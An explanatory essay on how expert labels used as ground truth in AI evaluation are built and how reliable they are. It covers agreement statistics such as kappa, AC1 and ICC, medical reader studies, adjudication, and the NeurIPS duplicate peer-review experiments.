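# When the Gold Standard Is Itself a Proxy: Expert Labels as Ground Truth in AI Evaluation

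## What a gold standard is and what it stands in for

In AI evaluation, a gold standard is the procedure whose verdicts evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. Often the procedure is to ask experts. For example, radiologists mark the tumours in a set of scans, or safety specialists sort a chatbot's replies into harmful and harmless. Each verdict is called a gold label. Evaluators use these labels to stand in for the target of the evaluation, which is what they want to know, such as whether the patient has cancer or whether the reply could hurt somebody. A gold label is evidence about the target, and the quality of that evidence ranges from excellent to poor.

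To score a system, evaluators collect items (exam questions, X-rays, transcripts), attach a gold label to each, run the system on the items and compare its outputs with the labels. When a question has one short answer, a program can make the comparison. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, it checks whether the model's final number equals the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used this kind of exact matching for at least part of their scoring. An essay or a piece of medical advice can't be scored this way, so a person or another model labels the system's answer after it is written. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used a language model as judge.

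### From the target to the published figure

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audits how sound Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, are on health. There are several steps between that target and the audit's headline number. Soundness can't be measured directly from the text, so the researchers used criteria from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote down, for each question, what a good answer should and should not contain. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections adds 7 points, while recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one subtracts 8. There were 41,180 criteria to grade across the Overviews, too many to do by hand, and the researchers' own coders had no clinical expertise. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, as the grader,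 and it gave the Overviews 38.2% of the available points.

The physicians' criteria stand in for medical soundness, GPT-4.1's verdicts stand in for the verdicts physicians would have given, and one percentage stands in for all the verdicts. Each substitution can introduce error. A physician may leave an important danger off the list, and GPT-4.1 may credit a paraphrase that a physician would reject. The overall score of 38.2% also combines accuracy, for which the Overviews earned 54.2% of the points, with completeness, for which they earned 21.6%, so it is not the share of statements that were correct.

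Agnoli and colleagues did check how closely the model's grading matched that of physicians. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with them at a macro-F1 of 0.707, where the maximum is 1. Physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. That makes the model a tolerable substitute for a physician applying the same criteria, though both scores are modest. The comparison doesn't test whether the criteria cover everything that matters, because a model could apply an incomplete list just as physicians would.

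### Counting a reference's errors

Suppose a chatbot has produced 1,000 responses, of which 10 are truly unsafe. The reference standard, say a panel of trained reviewers, checks them all. It catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, so it flags 9 of the 10 unsafe responses and about 10 of the 990 safe ones.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel flags it | 9 | about 10 | about 19 |
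| Panel passes it | 1 | about 980 | about 981 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Four quantities describe this table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of items in which the target is truly present, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity**, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the panel flags: 9 in 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 99%.
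- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 9 in about 19, a little under half.

The panel's precision is low because unsafe responses are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, the same panel would flag 90 of them along with 9 safe ones, and its precision would rise to 91%.

Plain accuracy hides the problem. The panel is right about 989 responses in 1,000, yet a panel that never flagged anything would be right about 990. Evaluators of rare events therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 0.62 here. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class of label.)

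In practice, evaluators see only the right-hand column. The panel flagged about 19 responses, and if evaluators treat those labels as correct, they will report an unsafe rate of 1.9%, nearly double the true one. Any system they score against these labels will lose credit for disagreeing with the ten false alarms. They could learn that the panel's sensitivity is 90% only by comparing its labels with a better standard.

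Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity are not fixed, since errors vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Automated safety judges behave similarly. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of safety questions, researchers put the questions through 21 kinds of transformation, and the judges' conflict with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. On the transformed questions, the best judge caught 63.52% of the responses labeled unsafe in the reference. A model had helped produce those labels, three experts had audited samples of them, and disputed labels were left out. The 63.52% is therefore a sensitivity relative to that reference, and dropping the disputed cases probably made the judges' task easier.

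### A term from medicine

Medicine took the phrase "gold standard" from money in the 1970s. Goodman (2016), in *Time to come off the gold standard*, dated its first appearance in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, to 1979 and counted more than 36,000 articles using it since. Jones and Podolsky (2015), in *The history and fate of the gold standard*, found an earlier use in a 1975 *Lancet* review of new diagnostic criteria for liver disease. The timing was odd, because the United States had abandoned the monetary gold standard in 1971.

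A gold standard can mean either the best test available or a test that makes no errors. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, used the first sense, describing it as the established alternative against which researchers should compare a new test. Bossuyt and colleagues call the best available method a reference standard and reserve "gold standard" for one that is free of error. For example, some diseases can be confirmed with certainty only at autopsy, so doctors use the best test available for living patients.

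A company that calls its expert labels "gold" is usually right in the practical sense that they are the best labels available. But scoring counts every mismatch as the system's mistake, which is correct only if the labels are gold in the ideal sense of being free of error.

Machine-learning researchers more often say "ground truth", a term used in remote sensing since the 1960s, originally for measurements made at ground level rather than readings of images from above. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that the name misleads, because people construct every ground truth through a series of choices. For example, the makers of a popular dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous took the labels from a field guide and grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. No record remains of which species those were, so a classifier that correctly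 calls one of them edible is marked wrong. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When the investigators relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types and trained a new model, it reached 92%.

These cases show that labels depend on choices and that different choices can change scores a lot. They do not show that the target also depends on those choices. A mushroom is poisonous or not regardless of how the dataset's makers labeled it.

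### How a gold set is built

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their organisation, Forum AI, makes gold labels for subjects such as news and politics. Forum AI first interviews senior practitioners, who look at the same AI outputs and explain how they judge them. A small in-house group turns the transcripts into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. The group tests each draft on examples until outside experts can apply it consistently.

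A largely different pool of experts, including tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat, then labels a varied set of responses under this protocol. Several experts label the same responses without seeing one another's labels, to test whether the standards are clear. When they disagree, a senior expert decides the gold label. Disputes that seem to reflect deep differences between reasonable people go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it cannot agree.

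The team also treats disagreement as a sign of a possible problem in the protocol, so if raters keep disagreeing about one standard, it revises the definition or the scale. It aims for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Like the better-known kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement. Once the protocol is final, the standards stay fixed, and engineers adjust an automated judge to reproduce the gold labels, with a target F1 above 0.70 on held-out examples.

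In a trial on AI answers about the news, two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted cited sources into six types with an alpha of 0.83. The automated judge then reached an F1 of 0.81 against the adjudicated labels. For political neutrality, the alpha was 0.72 and the F1 was 0.86. The experts' alpha for the direction of a response's political lean was 0.65, just short of the threshold.

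Trained people can evidently apply these rules consistently, and a model can imitate them, but that doesn't show the rules are right. Under Forum AI's standards, a model that refuses to argue a side the user asked for has failed at neutrality. Another panel might call the refusal neutral, which would reverse the gold labels on those items, and its raters could agree with one another just as well. Goldfarb and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim to have the best definition of neutrality, and they leave open whether an equally qualified panel would produce materially different labels.

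The same doubt affects their comparison with judges that had no expert guidance. At spotting bad sources, the judge built on the experts' standards reached a kappa of 0.79, while a judge that the same AI coding agent built from a minimal task description reached 0.03. The researchers conclude that expert reasoning supplies something a capable model lacks, and perhaps it does. But part of the gap must come from having the panel's definitions, because the panel's categories determined what counted as a bad source. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having those definitions from the effect of greater knowledge about sources.

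Smaller projects use a shorter version of this procedure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) studies AI agents on a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Two annotators gave each episode three yes-or-no labels without seeing any automated evaluator's verdict. They differed on 62 episodes, which they settled in a meeting, writing down a justification for each final label. The researchers also kept the original labels, without which a reader of the gold set could not tell which verdicts the annotators initially agreed on and which they had to discuss.

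### Three kinds of target

How much trust a gold label deserves depends on the kind of target. Some targets are facts that can be checked later. If a radiologist calls a shadow on a scan malignant, a pathologist can examine a biopsy. Pathologists also make mistakes, but the biopsy provides evidence that the scan did not contain. Some targets in AI evaluation are even easier to check. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example of whether a model's output is valid JSON, a structured data format, which a program can verify. For targets like these, an expert label is a shortcut, and evaluators can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a sample.

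Other targets are facts that are hard to check. Whether a model lied depends on what it believed, if it believed anything, and no test can settle that. Researchers who study human lying have faced a milder form of this problem for decades. They commonly tell some participants to lie and others to be truthful, then use the instruction as the label, although truthful accounts may contain false details and liars may borrow from real memories. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that only 36 reports, 12.46% of the total, used tasks that let researchers fully verify the statements, such as describing an object or recalling a video. Reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher when the labels were unverifiable. This is a correlation across studies, but it suggests that weak labels can make a lie detector look more accurate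 than it is.

With a third kind of target, people's judgments are part of the fact. If nobody who heard a joke took offence, even on reflection, it is hard to say what offensiveness they had all missed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the difference exact. Their basic model treats a label as a measurement with error:

label = true value of the item + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + accidents of the moment

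Difficulty covers ambiguous wording or a blurred image, habits include expertise and bias, and accidents include fatigue. In the first version, the true value belongs to the item, so two annotators who disagree cannot both be right. For tasks such as judging toxicity or sentiment, Chew and colleagues offer a second version in which the true label may differ between annotators, so two who disagree can both be right.

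Harm falls under more than one of these headings. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of the contested concepts that alignment benchmarks often measure. Among the 1,000 chatbot responses, one might be unsafe because it recommends a lethal dose of a drug, another because the system was trying to manipulate the reader, and another because it demeans a group of people. The panel gives all three the same label. A pharmacology reference would settle whether the dose is lethal, but whether the system was trying to manipulate the reader depends on something inside it that no reviewer can see, and whether the last response is demeaning depends partly on who is reading it.

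## How agreement between experts is measured

When nobody can look up the truth about an item, evaluators can ask a second expert to label it and check whether the two labels match. This tests reliability, which is how consistent the labels would be across raters or from one day to another. The resulting figures are easy to misread because the same two experts, labelling the same items, can score 0.42 or 0.98 depending on the formula.

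### Four statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for language researchers, James (2026) treats it as a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability when one label dominates. For example, two reviewers who each label nearly every chatbot reply safe will agree on most replies, even if neither reads them.

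Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the matches that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. If one rater flags a share p of the items and the other a share q, chance agreement equals pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. For ordered grades, such as the stages of a disease, researchers use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters if every item has the same number of labels.

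Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses how much each mismatch counts, for example 1 for any two different categories, or the squared difference between two numbers. This lets alpha handle categories, ranks and numerical scores. It also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits large projects in which no expert labels everything. For two raters with complete yes-or-no labels, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa. The two can differ because alpha estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, whereas kappa uses each rater's own rate of yes labels.

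The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for scores on a numerical scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

In a hypothetical example, several teachers mark the same essays. Differences in the essays' quality contribute a variance of 4, differences in the teachers' strictness contribute 1, and unexplained variation contributes 1. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the essays' quality, which is 4/6, or 0.67. If only the ranking of the essays matters, differences in strictness don't matter, so the researcher drops them from the formula and gets 4/5, or 0.80. If the final mark is the average of three teachers' marks, both kinds of error variance shrink to a third and the original ICC rises to 0.86. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in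 *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that nobody can interpret an ICC unless the researchers report these choices.

### When one label is rare

Two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies as unsafe, and 10 of the flagged replies are the same.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 |

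They agree on 980 replies, or 98%. But blind labelling at those rates would already give 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08% agreement, so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

If each rater had flagged 500 replies, including 490 that both flagged, they would still have agreed on 98% of all replies. But chance agreement would have been only 50%, so kappa would have been 0.96.

Some statisticians regard this drop as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. Kilem Gwet attributes it to the way kappa estimates chance agreement, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes his alternative, AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it estimates chance agreement as 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half, where r is the average share of items that the raters flag. In the rare-label example, this estimate is about 0.04, which gives an AC1 of 0.98. In the balanced example,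 AC1 and kappa are both 0.96.

Researchers who get a low kappa from lopsided labels often side with Gwet. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, found a kappa of exactly 0 on some subsets because one of the two annotators had given every item the common label. The study attributed this to the paradox and relied on AC1 and percent agreement, which were high. But an annotator who gave every item that label without reading it would have produced the same pattern. If one rater in the example flags nothing and the other flags 20 replies, percent agreement and AC1 both stay at 0.98, while kappa is 0. Zero seems the better description, since the first rater's labels don't help predict which replies the second will flag.

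*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Three domain experts checked a set of annotations and labeled nearly all of them correct. They agreed on 92.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.067. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the extreme prevalence of "correct" and prefer an adjusted version that treats the labels as equally common. But the low kappa also suggests that the experts hardly agreed on which annotations were wrong. If two experts rejected annotations equally often, these figures would mean that each rejected about 4% of them, and that when one expert rejected an annotation, the other did so only about one time in ten.

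In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated treatment advice, and the researchers interpreted the same pattern in the opposite way. For one label, the models often agreed but had low kappas, and the researchers concluded that the label's imbalance caused the high agreement. Safety labels are often imbalanced too, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa.

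Both camps have a point. Take the earlier review panel, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%, give it an equally skilled twin whose errors are unrelated to its own, and compare their labels on two sets of responses:

| Truly unsafe | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Precision of each panel's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 48% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 99% |

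The panels are equally skilled in both rows, yet kappa nearly doubles. Kappa therefore doesn't measure skill alone, and Geijer and colleagues are right to warn against comparing it across studies. But AC1 also depends on prevalence, and it is highest on the set where more than half of the flags are false alarms. For an evaluator looking for a rare harm, kappa is the more useful warning sign. Publishing all four counts, as in the table of flags above, takes little effort and lets readers compute any of these statistics.

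The words that researchers attach to kappa values add little. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guide. On this scale the twin panels move from moderate to substantial even though nobody has become better at the job. The threshold for strong agreement also varies. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* gives a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard, but adds in a footnote that many texts require 0.80. No single threshold can be right for every use, because a level of agreement that is fine for sorting customer complaints may be dangerous for diagnosing cancer.

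### From agreement to accuracy

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are correct. To infer accuracy from agreement, an evaluator has to assume something about how the raters make mistakes.

Take yes-or-no questions that each have one true answer, which leaves out matters on which experts may legitimately differ. Two raters are each right with probability a, and once the truth about an item is fixed, their errors are unrelated. (Statisticians call this conditional independence.) The raters agree when both are right, with probability a², and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)²:

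agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree on 85% of items, each rater's accuracy, a, is (1 + √0.7) / 2, or about 92%. (The equation has a second solution, 8%, for two raters who are nearly always wrong.) A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 98% of the time, which is the statistical case for using panels.

The 92% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so 15% disagreement means their average error rate is at least 7.5%. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. Without the independence assumption, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, which puts the 92% estimate near the top of the possible range.

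Even a modest amount of shared error lowers the accuracy that a given level of agreement implies. Suppose two raters make the same mistake on 10% of the items, and their errors on the other 90% are independent. To reach 85% agreement overall, they need to agree on 83.3% of the other items, which implies 91% accuracy there. Their accuracy over all the items is then 0.9 × 91%, or 82%. If a third rater makes the same mistakes on the same 10%, the majority vote is right 88% of the time, and adding more such raters can't raise that above 90%.

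Two graders who agree closely with each other may agree much less with a third. In *Accuracy and reliability of retinal photo grading for diabetic retinopathy*, two local graders scored photographs for damage caused by diabetes and matched each other with an ICC of 0.94. Their ICCs with an experienced grader in Australia were only 0.70 and 0.63. These figures don't show who was right, but a project that employed only the local graders would have published the 0.94 and had no sign of the disagreement.

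### Doctors reading the same cases

Medicine usually treats a pathologist's reading of a biopsy as the gold standard. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton et al., 2015) tested how well such readings agree. Three internationally recognised specialists read 240 breast biopsies independently, then met to settle every case on which they disagreed. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the cases, one slide per case, and placed each case in one of four categories: benign; atypia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts; or invasive cancer.

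Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the panel's diagnosis. The rate varied greatly by category:

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists matched it | Chose a milder category | Chose a more serious category | Panel members' own first readings matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

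Atypia is hard to diagnose partly because it lies in the middle of a continuum, so a pathologist can err in either direction. Pathologists also struggle to repeat their own diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reviewed the same material again after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but in only 53% of atypia cases. Elmore's participants matched the panel at similar rates. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

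The study angered many pathologists. Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes their concern that it seemed to suggest nearly a quarter of biopsy readings might be wrong. The 75.3% overall agreement rate is a poor basis for that conclusion, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4–10% of biopsies in practice, and the participants couldn't ask for more slides or a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The study therefore measured agreement with a panel whose accuracy is unknown. The 48% agreement rate for atypia is harder to dismiss, because oversampling atypia lowered the overall average without changing the rate for atypia itself.

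Eye specialists have the same trouble with intermediate disease. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists graded images for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. They matched the dataset's grade in 64.8% of all readings and 37.5% of readings of moderate disease. They matched it 86.3% of the time on the coarser question of whether the patient needed a referral.

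An overall rate also doesn't show which cases the experts agreed on. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* reports on three retina specialists in Poland who graded 670 eyes. They were unanimous on 385, almost all of which they graded "no retinopathy". All three agreed on the severity for only two of 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. The formula for accuracy assumes that raters are equally reliable on every item, which was clearly not true of these specialists.

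Comparing experts with each other sometimes shows that the problem is in the labels rather than in disagreement between the experts. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are public collections of several hundred thousand chest X-rays, labeled by a program that searched radiologists' written reports for diagnoses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists accepted only 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, but they differed from each other on only about a fifth of the images.

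The radiologists agreed with each other far more than with the labels, so the labels were more likely to be wrong. The original reports also point to label errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the report supported the radiologist on 64 of them. For one image, the labeling program had recorded pneumonia even though, according to the report, there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia". The sample included equal numbers of images for each label, so the acceptance rates don't give the error rate for the full collections. The radiologists also knew which label they were checking, which may have made their answers more similar.

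### What adjudication adds and what it can hide

Adjudication turns several experts' verdicts into one label, by vote, discussion or a senior expert's decision. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured what discussion adds to a vote. Three retina specialists first worked alone, grading photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until they reached a consensus.

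On the 1,813 usable images, each specialist working alone caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse, with very few false alarms. A majority vote would have caught 88%. The remaining 12%, or 25 images, were identified only in discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as free of disease. Discussion raised 97 grades above the majority grade and lowered 16. The weighted kappa between the majority vote and the consensus was still 0.91, so agreement can be rated "almost perfect" even when the vote misses about one in eight cases that are moderate or worse.

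Many of the misses were oversights. Three ophthalmologists had graded the same images, and a specialist examined the 193 on which their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Discussion corrects this sort of error well because one person can point to the spot and the others can look again. Other disputes were about the boundary between grades. The retina specialists resolved many of these by agreeing on finer definitions as they went along, so the discussion partly created the standard.

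A stricter test is whether a second panel would reach the same consensus. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists. The members of each panel read the X-rays alone, then exchanged comments online for two rounds and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, partly because it emphasises rare findings.

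| Finding | Two individual readers | Two panels, by majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung (airspace opacity) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

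Voting helped with every finding, but discussion clearly helped further only with fractures and oedema. Fractures are easy to overlook but easy to confirm, and the panels agreed just as well (0.75) if they skipped the discussion and recorded a fracture whenever at least one reader had seen it. For the other four findings, discussion resolved most disagreements within each panel but left the two panels about as far apart as before. On one X-ray, the readers disagreed about a pneumothorax, and after discussion one panel recorded it as present and the other as absent. An evaluator who saw only one panel's labels would not have known about the disagreement.

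Agreement figures can also make labels look more certain than they are. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a project in which two experts checked disputed labels in text datasets. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.486 when they worked alone and 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. Thomas and colleagues take the rise as a sign of better labels and compare the 0.851 with GPT-4's 0.706. The labels may well have improved, but a kappa computed after discussion mostly measures whether the discussion resolved the disagreements. It would have been 1 if one expert had simply given way every time. Only the 0.486 measures how far the experts agreed independently, and it comes from unusually hard items, because they reviewed only cases where language models had contradicted the original label.

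Experts may defer to colleagues who are more senior or more confident. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' identities from one another to weaken the "dominant voice in the room". Krause's specialists, by contrast, held some sessions live. A final label can't show whether a doctor changed her mind because she saw the lesion or because a senior colleague insisted. Keeping the original verdicts, as the customer-service benchmark's annotators did, at least shows how often people changed their minds and toward whose view.

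Adjudication also doesn't correct mistakes that all the readers share. Elmore's panel and Krause's specialists discussed only the cases they had disagreed on. One biopsy in Elmore's study was mostly DCIS with a tiny spot of invasive cancer, which two of the three panel members missed at first. A majority vote would have recorded DCIS, but discussion corrected the diagnosis. If the third member had also missed the spot, the panel would have been unanimous and would not have discussed the case. If three readers each independently miss a quarter of true cases, all three miss one true case in 64, or more if the same cases are hard for everyone. A panel can estimate how many such errors remain by re-examining a random sample of its unanimous cases, preferably with evidence the first readers lacked, such as more slides from the same biopsy.

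## Peer review run twice on the same papers

Most studies of expert agreement compare individual verdicts, but many gold labels come from adjudication. The direct way to test the reliability of adjudication is to repeat the whole procedure with different people. Few organisations do this because it doubles the cost. The two X-ray panels that Duggan and colleagues compared are one example. On a much larger scale, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice put about a tenth of their submissions through two separate reviews.

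Conference review works much like the adjudication of medical images. Usually three or more reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10 and write comments, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers) recommends accepting or rejecting it. The decision is a label that stands in for the merit of the research, and developers of AI reviewers now use it as ground truth.

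### The 2014 and 2021 experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups, and had each group review those papers independently. Four of the papers dropped out. The area chairs knew which papers were being reviewed twice, but the reviewers did not.

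By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. That year's chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, repeated the experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees. This time nobody on the committees knew about the experiment.

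| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If NeurIPS had rerun its review with a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Rejections were more stable. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. The 2014 estimate of one half was very uncertain because it was based on fewer than 90 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment confirmed the estimate with five times as many papers.

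Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the 23.0% with a lottery. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have split on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The actual rate of splits was therefore about 35% lower than chance. This improvement on chance is kappa under another name, because rearranging the formula for kappa gives

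kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) = 1 − 23.0 / 35.1 ≈ 0.345

The 2014 counts give a kappa of 0.33. Even the 2021 value slightly overstates agreement, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Both committees would probably have rejected most of these, but neither decided on them. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31.

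The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when the reviews first came in and at 0.586 at the end. The authors' replies and the reviewers' discussions in between brought the committees hardly any closer together. Duggan's X-ray panels also barely converged on four of their six findings.

One weakness of the design is that authors knew their papers were being reviewed twice. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only to the committee that had given the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on only one copy. These one-sided replies might have made the committees disagree more, but they can explain very few of the 203 splits, because NeurIPS accepted nearly every paper that either committee wanted and accepted only two of those 50.

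### Close calls and serious disagreements

The share of papers on which the committees disagreed falls from 23.0% to 16.0% under a more lenient count. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down, and Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to reclassify some disagreements. They counted a rejection as consistent with an acceptance if the acceptance was marked as a candidate to move down. They did the same if the rejection was marked as a candidate to move up, provided the other committee had recommended nothing higher than an ordinary acceptance.

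The chairs also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 split papers, and area chairs from both committees answered for 18.

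The 16.0% figure fairly describes how often the committees seriously disagreed, but it can't be compared with the 35.1% for a lottery, because two lotteries would also agree more often if near misses counted as agreement. It also doesn't help anyone who later uses the decisions as labels, because a paper that could have gone either way enters the dataset simply as "accept" or "reject".

In some of the splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. An evaluator who had only one committee's reviews would have counted its decisions on those 24 papers among the most trustworthy labels.

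### Picking only a few papers

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as spotlights or oral presentations. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these grades, along with the area chairs' notes on close decisions, to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Committees split on | Split expected by chance | Improvement on chance | Accepted papers the other committee rejects |
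|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 8% | 89% |
| Actual choices, minus posters near the line | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 25% | 63% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% | 51% |
| Actual choices, plus rejections near the line | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 35% | 43% |

(For the first row Beygelzimer and colleagues print a split of 5.8%, but their own counts give 5.4%.)

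The strictest conference has the fewest split decisions, but only because two committees that reject nearly every paper will agree on nearly every paper. The committees hardly agreed on which papers to honour. One chose 29, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Noise in the scores can explain much of this. A paper reaches the top of a committee's list partly on merit and partly because it happened to get reviewers who liked it. A higher cutoff requires more of both, but only the merit carries over to the second committee. Suppose the two committees' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at the observed 0.586. If each committee accepts its top 22.7%, it should reject about 49% of the papers the other accepts, close to the actual 50.6%. If each accepts only its top 3.1%, it should reject about 74% of them.

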